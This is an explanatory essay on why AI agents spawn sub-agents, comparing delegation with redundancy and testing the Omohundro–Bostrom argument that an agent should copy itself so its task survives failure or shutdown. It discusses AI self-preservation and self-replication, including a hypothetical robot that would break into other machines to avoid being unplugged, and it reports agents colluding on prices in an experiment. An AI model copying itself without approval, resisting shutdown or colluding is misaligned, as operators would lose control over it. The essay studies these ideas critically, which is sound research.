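# Redundancy and Delegation as Reasons for AI Agents to Create Sub-Agents

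## What sub-agents are, and how duplicating work differs from dividing it

An AI agent built on a language model can start other agents, called sub-agents, while it works. Sometimes the sub-agents repeat the same work, so that one bad attempt does not make the task fail. More often, each does a different part of the task. Both arrangements are called "multi-agent systems", although repeating work raises the task's chance of success and dividing it lowers that chance.

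### Agents, orchestrators and sub-agents

In general, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions toward a goal. Here a language model chooses the actions. It is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its engineering account *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or a command line, and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes again, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on its turns.

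The text grows with every turn, but a model can consider only a limited amount at once. This limit is the *context window*, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). In Anthropic's research system, the software cut off any text beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory before it began. Problems can start well below the limit. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with leftovers from earlier subtasks.

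An *orchestrator* is an agent that starts other agents, assigns their work and combines their results. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work or to repeat it. Starting a sub-agent works much like any other tool call. The orchestrator writes an instruction, and the surrounding software opens a new loop with a fresh context window. The sub-agent runs its own searches or commands, and the orchestrator receives only its final text as the result of the call, not everything else it read. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a technical problem and also look up an order. If the support agent fetches the order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history enter its context and stay there, whereas a sub-agent can fetch the order and return only the 50 to 100 tokens the support agent needs.

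The research system works the same way on a larger scale. The lead agent splits a question into aspects, starts several sub-agents in parallel, waits for all of them to finish, reads their findings and decides whether to start more.

Handing over part of a task in this way, together with the authority to do it, is *delegation*. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses roughly this definition, the transfer of authority to execute a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind add that delegation assigns responsibility, and so accountability for the outcome, which splitting a task does not. The first definition seems to fit current sub-agents better, because a sub-agent that has ended cannot be held accountable, and accountability falls back on whoever runs the system. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation on contract law, lets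 an agent pass part of its delegated authority to another agent. It also describes a depth-bounded form, in which the chain of delegation may not exceed a fixed length.

### Copies, specialists, successors and programs

Most sub-agents are not copies of the agent that starts them, even when the same model drives both. A *copy* is a second running instance of the same system with the same goal. The sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are specialists. Each has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Explore, one of the built-in types, can read files but cannot write or edit them, so it could not finish the job if the agent that started it crashed.

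Claude Code does offer something closer to a copy. Anthropic lists forking the current conversation among the things a user can do with sub-agents. Mejba, a blogger who tested the feature for two weeks, says forks inherit the entire conversation history, though this is only one user's account. Even with that history, a fork keeps its parent's goal only if its next instruction doesn't change that goal.

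A *successor* is a different agent, usually an improved one, that takes over a goal from the agent that created it. A plain program, such as a script an agent writes to retry a failed download every hour, is not an agent because it makes no choices. Tomašev and colleagues likewise distinguish delegation from the "rudimentary outsourcing" that a system subroutine can handle. This distinction matters when someone argues that an agent needs other agents, because a file or a restart script may do the job just as well.

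Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which end once they have returned a result, from "teammates", which keep running across many assignments and build up knowledge of their part of the work. Because an ordinary sub-agent ends after one bounded job, it is a poor backup for its orchestrator.

### A designer's reasons and an agent's reasons

Three proposed motives for creating agents concern things going wrong. *Mission continuity* means the task continues after the agent doing it fails or stops. *Fault tolerance* means the result is correct even if a component goes wrong. *Knowledge preservation* means an agent's findings remain available after its context window overflows or its run ends. Most systems in use have a different motive, delegation, in which other agents take parts of the work so that it gets done, or gets done better. Anthropic recommends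 several agents in three situations, none of which involves keeping a task going through a crash: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the job can run in parallel, and when specialists with fewer tools would do better.

Any of the four motives could belong to a designer or to an agent, and discussions often fail to distinguish the two. A designer has reason to build a system of many agents if it serves users better than one agent would, for example by tolerating faults. In *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, Anthropic explains that an orchestrator's failure halts everything below it, whereas agents that read and write a shared store can continue when one of them stops. It recommends the shared store for systems that must have no single point of failure. This advice to engineers doesn't imply that any agent in the system has its own reason to create others.

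An agent's reason for creating another agent would have to be *instrumental*, meaning that doing so would serve a goal the agent already has. According to the argument for self-copying, an agent with almost any task has such a reason, which is to make sure work on the task continues after the agent is gone. This reason would require only a task and some ability to plan, not a secret agenda or a wish to survive, and it would not depend on the designer's intentions.

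Seeing an agent start sub-agents does not show whose reasons are behind it. In Anthropic's order-lookup example, ordinary code starts the sub-agent if the customer's message calls for order details, so the choice is entirely the programmer's. In Claude Code, the model decides when to start a sub-agent by matching the task against descriptions people have written for each one, and the operator can remove the option by denying the model a single tool. Even starting too many sub-agents is weak evidence of a survival motive, because poor calibration can explain it well enough. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The engineers attributed this to bad judgement about effort and added rules to the prompt: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

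### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineering has standard terms that apply fairly well to agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never affect the output, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. Put simply, a fault is a defect in a component, and a failure is a wrong or missing final result. *Reliability* is the continuity of correct service, which for an agent with a single task means the probability of a correct result.

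Anthropic's research system provides an example of this chain. The lead agent gave its sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The vague instruction was the fault, and the overlapping, incomplete findings were the error. The system would have failed only if the gap had reached the user's report. When a sub-agent fails, its failure is in turn a fault in the system above it.

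Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish an outage, which a failure causes, from a shutdown, which is an intentional halt by someone authorized to order it. An agent has not failed in this sense if its operator stopped it.

Fault tolerance means avoiding failures despite faults, and the usual way to achieve it is *redundancy*, which means assigning more components to a job than it needs so that the job still gets done if some of them fail. The two sub-agents that searched the same supply chains duplicated work without providing useful redundancy, because nobody had planned to compare their answers. Their overlap also used effort that was needed for the parts of the question left uncovered.

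### Steps in series and attempts in parallel

NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a chapter of an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard models for working out the reliability of a whole from its parts. A *series* system fails as soon as one component fails. If the components fail independently, their reliabilities multiply:

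R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The formula, usually called Lusser's law, dates from the Second World War. A US military handbook on the Naval Sea Systems Command website traces it to the team that built the German V-1 missile.

When a task is divided into parts that must all succeed, those parts are in series. Ten delegated steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

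Delegation isn't responsible for the entire drop, because one agent doing the same ten steps alone also does them in series. Delegation adds handoffs, the points where work and information pass from one agent to another, and Anthropic counts every additional agent as another potential point of failure. But it may also improve the work on each step, because the agent doing it has an uncluttered context. Suppose, for illustration, that delegation raises each step's success rate from 95% to 97%, but each handoff passes on what is needed only 98% of the time. The two effects nearly cancel (0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95), and the whole task still succeeds about 60% of the time.

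A *parallel* system fails only when every component has failed, which is why, as TU Delft's *System Reliability* notes, engineers often describe it as redundant. Here the probabilities of failure multiply:

F = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

If three independent attempts each fail 5% of the time, all three fail with probability 0.05³, or about once in 8,000 tasks. The task as a whole fails that rarely only if one good result is enough and something can recognise it. NIST's "r out of n" model covers systems in which at least r of n components must work. If at least two of the three attempts must be right, as in majority voting, the whole fails about once in 138 tasks.

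| Arrangement, with each attempt at a step succeeding 95% of the time | Whole succeeds |
|---|---|
| One step, one attempt | 95% |
| Ten steps, all needed | 60% |
| One step, any one of three attempts is enough | 99.99% |
| One step, two of three attempts must be right | 99.3% |
| Ten steps, the entire chain run three times, one good run is enough | 93.5% |
| Ten steps, each attempted three times, one good attempt per step is enough | 99.9% |

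The last two rows both use thirty attempts. Repeating each step works far better than repeating the whole run, because a single mistake then ruins one attempt at a step rather than the entire run. But it requires a check after every step instead of one at the end.

These figures depend heavily on the check. If it works 99% of the time and is in series with the three attempts, the whole system fails about once in a hundred tasks instead of once in 8,000. Improving the check would then reduce failures much more than adding attempts, which would have almost no effect.

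Independence matters just as much. If outcomes always succeed or fail together, a chain of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time rather than 60%, but three attempts at the same task also succeed only 95% of the time, so the two extra attempts are wasted.

People who test agents have a pair of measures that match the two arrangements. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all k do. Schmid, in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, gives the usual estimate of pass@k from n recorded attempts of which c were correct:

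pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. An agent that got five of ten attempts right scores 92% on pass@3. On pass^3 the same record yields 8%. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, objects to the popularity of pass@k as a score for agents, and a die makes the trouble plain: ten throws produce at least one six 84% of the time, but the die has not become any better at throwing sixes. The measure is fair where a user really can make k attempts and pick out the good one. Where every delegated step has to work, pass^k is much closer to what the user will experience.

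In a *standby* system, the redundant component stays off until the main one fails. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer runs for 30 months on average before it fails. The probe has a 45% chance of completing a two-year mission with one computer and an 81% chance with a second on standby. Running both from the start would give about 70%, because both could fail at any point in the trip. An agent that keeps a copy in reserve would be using a standby system. NIST assumes that switching to the spare computer works and that it can take over at once, but a spare agent would also have to know how far the work had progressed.

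## The argument that an agent should copy itself so that its task survives

The idea that an agent has its own reason to keep a spare copy of itself goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, is a robot built only to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, which is a terrible outcome judged by chess alone, so a robot that plans ahead would act to prevent it. Omohundro also predicted that the robot would break into other machines and copy itself, but he gave no separate argument for the copying in the lecture.

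*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a system can protect itself against damage or destruction by replicating itself or by creating "proxy agents", other agents that promote its goals. Damage is usually confined to one place, so the copies or proxies should be far apart. The loss of any one of them then matters less. A proxy doesn't have to resemble the agent that made it, as long as it works toward the same goals.

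Omohundro also gave a second reason for copying, which is to increase output. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a chess player should copy itself if it can play more chess that way. Two robots play more games than one even if neither ever breaks down, so this reason does not depend on the risk of failure.

### Instrumental convergence and exact duplicates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the underlying idea more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that some things are useful for achieving almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is first on his list. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often help achieve it by continuing to exist, which gives the agent a reason to survive even if it places no value on its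 own survival. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom adds that a software agent that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular running instance, because its copies can continue to pursue the goal. Omohundro thought a replicated system would usually still protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies'.

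Neither author sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to need six premises:

1. The goal requires action in the future.
2. The agent may fail before it has taken that action.
3. Another agent would pursue the same goal.
4. The two agents would not fail together.
5. The second agent costs less than it adds.
6. Nothing cheaper would do the same job.

Bostrom's account of self-preservation covers an agent's need to act in the future and the risk that it fails before then. Omohundro describes proxies that share the agent's goal, and he advises dispersing them so that they don't all fail together. Both accept that the resources required matter, and Bostrom says that agents without technology that uses few resources may often find that acquiring more isn't worth using any they have. They give the least attention to whether a protection that takes fewer resources would be enough, although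 Omohundro lists some, such as tougher hardware and redundant storage with error detection.

The chess robot, though, stops because a person unplugs it. Unlike a crash, that shutdown raises questions about authority.

### A task worth 100

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 100 if a task is done and 0 if it isn't. The agent fails with probability 0.2, so its expected payoff alone is 0.8 × 100 = 80. It can make a copy with the same failure rate, which reduces its payoff by 5, and the two fail independently. The copy makes a difference only if the original fails and the copy succeeds, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The copy therefore adds 16 to the expected payoff, and the agent gains 11 on net by making it.

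In general, if the task is worth V, the original fails with probability p and the copy fails with probability q, a copy that costs c pays for itself when

p × (1 − q) × V > c

If a task is worth 100, making a copy uses resources worth 5, and the agent and its copy have equal failure rates, the agent has no reason to copy itself when it fails less than about 5.3% of the time. Copying is also not worthwhile when the failure rate is above about 94.7%, because the copy would almost certainly fail too.

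A second copy would matter only if the original and the first copy had both failed. It would add 0.04 × 0.8 × 100 = 3.2, which is less than its price, so the argument supports only one backup here. The calculation also confirms Bostrom's point about duplicates. Losing the original for certain would reduce the expected value from 80 to zero without a copy, but only from 96 to 80 with a copy running.

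Now suppose an outside service will restart the agent after a failure for a fee of 1, and the restarted agent again has an 80% chance of finishing. The restart adds 16, the same as the copy did.

| Arrangement | Task gets done | Price | Expected value after the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80% | 0 | 80 |
| Agent and one copy | 96% | 5 | 91 |
| Agent and two copies | 99.2% | 10 | 89.2 |
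| Agent and restart service | 96% | 1 | 95 |
| Agent, restart service and one copy | 99.2% | 6 | 93.2 |

Once the service exists, a copy costs 5 but adds only 3.2, so it is no longer worth making. The agent has the same goal and is no less likely to fail at the first attempt, but it now has a cheaper way to get the task done.

This depends on how reliably the restart works. If it works only half the time, a copy adds 9.6 and is again worth making. With these numbers, the restart has to work at least about 86% of the time before the copy becomes a waste. Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples tend to involve agents that have no such help. The chess robot's surroundings are hostile, and Bostrom's self-replicating space probes are too far away for anyone to reach. An ordinary commercial agent in a data centre does have this help, because restarting crashed programs is routine there.

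The example favors copying in other ways too. It assumes that the copy pursues the task, and if the chance of that were below about 31%, the copy would not be worth making. The copy would also add nothing if the two agents always failed together. The example also leaves out any harm from finishing the task twice, which happens 64% of the time when both agents run from the start. That is harmless if the task is to find a fact, but not if it is to pay an invoice or order a machine part. If a duplicate result did damage worth more than about 17, the agent would do better without the copy.

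### One program on many machines

Even when restarts are unavailable, redundancy doesn't require a second agent. A single program can run across thousands of computers and keep its important data on several disks. If half the computers stop, the program continues more slowly. This addresses Omohundro's concern about localized damage, and there is still only one agent, because one decision process directs all the machines. Omohundro himself recommends dispersing a system's information and dispersing its copies as separate measures.

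Spreading one program over several machines protects it only against losing machines. If its one decision process adopts a bad plan, every machine carries out that plan. A defender of copying could raise this point, but an exact copy given the same information may well adopt the same plan, so this is a reason to add a different agent rather than a copy. A better answer is that signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a program spread over both planets would have to make its quick decisions locally, and its two halves would begin to look like two agents.

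The dispute is then partly about how to count agents. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to distinguish software processes by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that measure, two copies with the same goal could be much the same as one program running in two places. The difference still matters in practice to an engineer, because separate agents have to coordinate and can disagree.

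### Goals that give no reason to copy

The argument is weakest for short tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell famously said that an agent can't fetch coffee if it is dead, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that survival is useful to such an agent only until it has fetched the coffee. The paper is concerned with goals of broader scope, which give an agent longer-lasting reasons to survive.

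Suppose the agent in the example has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of work, while the task is still worth 100 and the copy still costs 5. A five-hour task has a 4.9% chance of failing, and a copy adds about 4.7 in expected value, slightly too little to be worth making. For a six-hour task, a copy adds about 5.5, so it is worth making. The 20% failure rate in the original example corresponds to about 22 hours of work.

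An agent with a bounded goal may still have reason to keep working after it reaches that goal. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, because each check makes success very slightly more certain. He says this could continue without limit if it had no relevant cost to the agent. Backup copies follow the same pattern. In the example, each further copy adds a fifth of what the previous one added (16, then 3.2, then 0.64), which is never quite zero. The agent would therefore always have some reason to make another copy if copies were free, but it would stop after two if each cost 1. The cost of copies limits their number more than the size of the goal does.

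Some goals refer to the agent that has them. If the chess robot's goal is for good players to lose at chess, a copy's wins count as much as its own, but they don't count at all if its goal is to win the games itself. Omohundro acknowledges that the extra value of replicas depends on the precise formulation of the goal. Even an exact copy may become a rival. If a trading agent's goal is "my account should hold the most money", its copy has the same goal in the same words, but "my account" now refers to a different account. Omohundro also accepts that his drives don't apply to "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, though he thinks these are irrelevant to most real systems.

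Other agents may have no stable goal at all. Omohundro argued in his 2008 lecture that self-improving systems would tend to acquire one. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy, so it has an incentive to make its preferences consistent. Bostrom is more cautious about a related argument concerning beliefs. He says that an agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but that an agent that doesn't expect to meet one has little reason to work towards perfect coherence. The same caution seems right for preferences. An agent that works on a task for an hour and then ends has little opportunity to lose anything by being inconsistent, and it may never form any preference about what happens after it stops.

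### Gallow's objection: useful to have is not the same as worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. He begins by separating two claims that Bostrom conflates, that something would be useful to an agent and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failing. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself or gather resources would only delay the milk. Making a copy of itself would also cause a delay, so it would be rational only if the risk of failure were large enough to justify that delay.

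So far this is a demand to count the costs, which the six premises already do. Gallow's main result goes further. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires nobody knows anything. He represents the desires by a function D that gives every possible world W a number, higher the better the world satisfies them. The expected utility of an act A is then

Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W on the supposition that Sia does A. Gallow draws D at random in such a way that no world has a head start: every world has the same expected score, scores above and below it are equally likely, and the score of one world reveals nothing about the score of another. Under these conditions, for any two acts A and B, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A.

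If an agent's desires are chosen at random and its only options are to make a copy or not, the odds that it will prefer to make one are even. Its desires needn't include a task that a copy could finish, and they are as likely to favour worlds with fewer copies as worlds with more.

Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more options. She leans toward acts that leave less to chance, toward acts that allow more choices later, and in many decisions toward keeping her present desires. He finds no bias toward survival as such. In one of his cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Playing has a one-in-six chance of killing her, but she gets the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

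The preference for leaving less to chance could favour a backup. If the only uncertainty were whether the task gets done, raising the probability of success from 80% to 96% would make the outcome more predictable. But adding a second agent may make everything else less predictable. Gallow similarly says that if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it.

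The obvious weakness is treating an agent's goals as a random draw from all possible desires. Developers train an agent for particular kinds of work and users give it particular tasks, so its goals are nothing like a random sample. Gallow grants that this is a fair concern about Bostrom's argument but sets it aside, because he wants to test the thesis on the terms of those who say that intelligence is compatible with any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies more directly that if a goal requires some period of continued operation, stopping early makes the agent achieve less of it by definition, whatever randomly chosen agents would tend to do.

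With that reply, the argument works for an agent with a known long task, but it no longer shows that almost any agent would have the same reason to copy itself. The reply also shows only that the agent counts an early stop as a loss, and that loss may still be smaller than the downsides of preventing it.

An agent also usually has more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that even if self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve them all together, and that nobody can say what the agent is likely to do without knowing its goals and their weights. Suppose the agent in the example also cares about not starting processes that its operator hasn't approved, and gives this a weight of 12. An unapproved copy now adds 16 but takes away 17, so the agent is better off without it.

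### The timing problem

A second philosophical objection concerns goal preservation, the claim that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals because it is then more likely to achieve them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that this claim is false. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it hasn't yet failed while it has the goal, and it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unachieved.

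Critics in an online discussion of the paper thought this placed the mistake at the wrong moment. In one critic's adaptation of an example from the paper, Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and is rejecting something she needs to achieve it. The paper's reply is that making sure one will lack the means later is normally irrational, but not when the missing means is the goal itself.

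Much depends on how the agent evaluates the future. It might judge every later moment by the goal it has now, or it might judge each moment by whatever goal it will have then. Written out, with V for the goal and s for the state of the world at time t, these are

Σ V₀(sₜ) and Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

An agent that maximizes the sum on the left has a clear reason to protect its goal. One commenter pointed out that an agent maximizing the sum on the right would do best to switch immediately to a very easy goal. Southan answered that his argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function and doesn't predict what agents will do. He agreed that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and denied only that instrumental rationality requires it. The critics seem to be right about agents built to maximize the sum on the left, which is what most of the critics meant by having a goal. But such an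 agent protects its goal because of how it was built, and the convergence thesis was meant to cover all rational agents.

Southan, Ward and Semler's timing argument does not directly rule out backups. An agent that crashes hasn't abandoned its goal, and a copy is an ordinary means to that goal, like a spare tyre. Few people would accept that instrumental rationality never requires parents who want to provide for their children to write a will, but this would follow if the argument extended to agents that cease to exist, since the parents are dead by the time the money goes to the wrong people.

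The objection is a bigger problem for the premise that another agent would pursue the same goal. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the copy's rationality doesn't ensure that it will keep the goal, because it could drop the task an hour after it starts without making any mistake in its reasoning. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires keep them more often than they change them, at least in simple decisions, offers some reassurance but no guarantee. An agent deciding whether to spend 5 on a copy would therefore need to know something about that particular copy.

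## Whether a copy or successor would pursue the same goal

If an agent is less sure of its copies' commitment to the goal than of its own, as Omohundro expected, it has to decide how much doubt it can afford. In the task worth 100, a copy added 16 to the expected payoff and cost 5. Now suppose the copy *diverges* with probability d, meaning that it ends up pursuing something else. A diverging copy adds nothing and does damage worth 100, perhaps by undoing the original's work. Making the copy then pays only if

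16(1 − d) − 100d − 5 > 0

which requires d to be below about 9.5%. In general, if a faithful copy adds g, any copy costs c and a diverging one does damage L, the condition is

d < (g − c) / (g + L)

Most of the variation comes from L. The limit is 69% with no damage, as the original example implies, and about 1.1% with damage of 1,000.

Omohundro's doubt may not apply to an exact copy. At the moment of copying, any evidence the original has about its own goal is equally good evidence about the copy's. The original can become more certain of its own goal than of the copy's only after the two have had different experiences, whereas a successor differs from the original from the start.

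### Salib's argument against building an improved successor

The Alignment Forum's *Successor alignment* page describes the problem an AI faces in building a more capable AI that is aligned to it, meaning roughly that the new AI serves the old one's goals. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people. If so, most AIs that could build a better successor would have good reason not to.

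Salib asks what would happen if an AI that makes paper clips built a more powerful AI and told it to collect steel. The steel collector might take apart the hardware its creator runs on, and destroy the creator if it resisted. Giving the successor the same objective doesn't necessarily help. If training rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for metal, and the successor is stronger.

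Even if the paper-clip AI tied both systems to a single score, Salib argues, their goals could differ because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that went along with reward during training but isn't what the designers meant to reward. He cites an AI that learned to open locked chests with keys in training, where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In the same way, the paper-clip AI may have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that. The successor would make more paper clips but fail by the standard of the AI that built it. The older AI couldn't copy its real goal into the new one either, because training spreads such a goal over billions of numbers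 that nobody knew how to interpret when Salib was writing.

An AI has this reason to hold back only if it can see the danger and can't yet align a successor. Salib thinks AIs will first become able to see the danger, then to build better AIs, and finally to align them. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition is a big assumption, since developers decide whether to train the next model.

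The risk of losing the original goal grows over a long line of successors. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), a theoretical analysis, concludes that an agent that optimizes imperfectly can become exponentially less aligned as it modifies itself, whereas limited knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. Even if each change had a 95% chance of preserving the goal, the chance of preserving it through ten changes would be only about 60%, the same as for ten delegated steps.

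### Replies to Salib, and the case of exact copies

Salib's argument applies much less to exact copies. Copying involves no new training, so it creates no new opportunity for misgeneralization, and Salib grants that the copy would start with the same goals. He still has two worries. The first is that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals. The second is that an AI's goals will probably refer to the AI that has them, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself.

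The claim that an AI's goals would refer to itself by default seems overstated. An AI that was the only one making paper clips in training would have received the same reward whether it valued "paper clips I make" or just "paper clips". Since the reward doesn't favour either goal, it is no reason to expect the self-referring one by default.

An exact copy is also often the better choice for an agent that wants only a backup. In the task worth 100, suppose an improved successor would fail 5% of the time instead of 20%. Because a backup matters only if the original fails, the successor would add 19, compared with 16 for a copy. If the copy has a 1% chance of diverging and both require the same resources, the successor is the better choice only if its chance of diverging is below about 3.5%. A successor could be worth far more in an open-ended task, where greater ability helps even if nothing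 fails.

Readers of the forum version of the paper objected that an AI could become more capable without designing a successor. One pointed out that people already improve themselves with medication and deliberate practice, and that an uploaded human mind could comfortably switch to faster processors. Another suggested that an AI could build better models of the world, make more copies of itself or use narrow AIs "as fingers". Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but he thought they were less likely to transform an AI's abilities.

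Another suggestion was to change the AI in small steps, check each one and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that a version whose goals had shifted wouldn't want to go back. This is a good answer if the changed AI controls the backup, but the AI's preferences matter much less if someone else does.

One reader also proposed deleting every copy after a short time or at the end of its assigned task, and allowing no copies of copies. Ordinary sub-agents already end when their job does, so the proposal suits them better than it suits a backup. A backup has to last as long as the task it protects, which gives its goals more time to drift.

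### Why an agent that needs proof cannot fully trust its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a different difficulty in their 2013 paper on *tiling agents*. LessWrong's page on the term says an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only after proving that the action serves the goal. Such an agent can face this difficulty even if its successor has exactly the same goal.

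Suppose an agent controls the valves of a water tank and opens a valve only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that doing so is safe. To build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, the agent must first prove that building it is safe, because that is also an action.

1. The builder knows that the successor will open a valve only if it has a proof that opening it is safe.
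2. The builder can't check those proofs in advance. The successor is useful largely because it will find proofs that the builder hasn't found.
3. The builder therefore needs a general guarantee: for any valve, if the axioms prove that opening it is safe, then opening it really is safe.
4. It has to prove this guarantee from its own axioms, which are also the successor's.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, stands in the way. It states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can already prove S.
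6. So if the builder could prove the guarantee, it could also prove that every valve is safe to open, including one that would flood the building. Its proofs would be worthless.

The theorem is surprising because assuming that one's own proofs are correct looks harmless. Suppose a system can prove the guarantee for some statement S, and let L be the self-referential statement "if L has a proof, then S is true". If L had a proof, the system could confirm that fact and combine it with L to prove S. By the guarantee, S would then be true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L states, so the reasoning is a proof of L. Since L has a proof, S is true, and the argument used no evidence about S except the guarantee.

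This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The builder can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the builder's own axioms can show to be reliable, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. It could give its results to the first agent, which would no longer have to approve in advance every judgement the second might make. For a machine that rewrites itself, the equivalent would be a limit on which parts of its code it may change.

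An agent of this kind can't prove that its own reasoning is sound, even before any modification, so the obstacle also applies to trusting its future self. It therefore gives the agent no reason to trust itself more than its copy.

Present-day agents act without proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) noted that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning instead of logic. An agent that works with probabilities can make a copy if it puts d at 2%, without proof that d is zero. The obstacle is more relevant to anyone who wants a guarantee covering a whole line of successors. It also affects more than proof-seeking machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two that don't. More recent work also considers reasoners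 with limited computing power. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski models human progress and AI progress as two such reasoners and asks when one should trust the other.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related limit on automatic checks. For sufficiently expressive agents, no program that always reaches a decision can accept every replacement that improves on the original agent and reject all others. The proof again relies on self-reference, because an agent that can consult the checker about its own case can behave in whatever way makes the verdict wrong. A checker can still be safe if it rejects some good replacements. An exact copy doesn't need such a checker, because comparing the two files confirms that the programs are identical.

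### How exact copies come apart

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the model underneath. A copy with the same software and model can therefore still behave differently, but any lasting difference must come from its context, apart from chance in how the model picks its words.

Much of an agent's goal is also in its context. A language model has the goal of repairing a particular customer's website only because someone wrote that goal down, so a new instruction can give even a fork of the same conversation a different goal.

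An instruction containing words like "I" or "here" can give a copy a different goal because those words can refer to something else when the copy reads them, as "my account" did for the trading agent's copy. If an agent in Dublin has the instruction "keep the service here running" and starts a copy in Singapore, the copy may take "here" to mean Singapore and let the Dublin service fail. Writing "the service in Dublin" instead fixes the problem, but the agent or its designer has to notice it first. This fix isn't available for a goal acquired in training, which has no text to correct.

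Copies of an agent won't necessarily work against each other, even if each has a goal that refers to itself. In one of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods in a pricing game, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the agents all defected at the same time and did badly overall.

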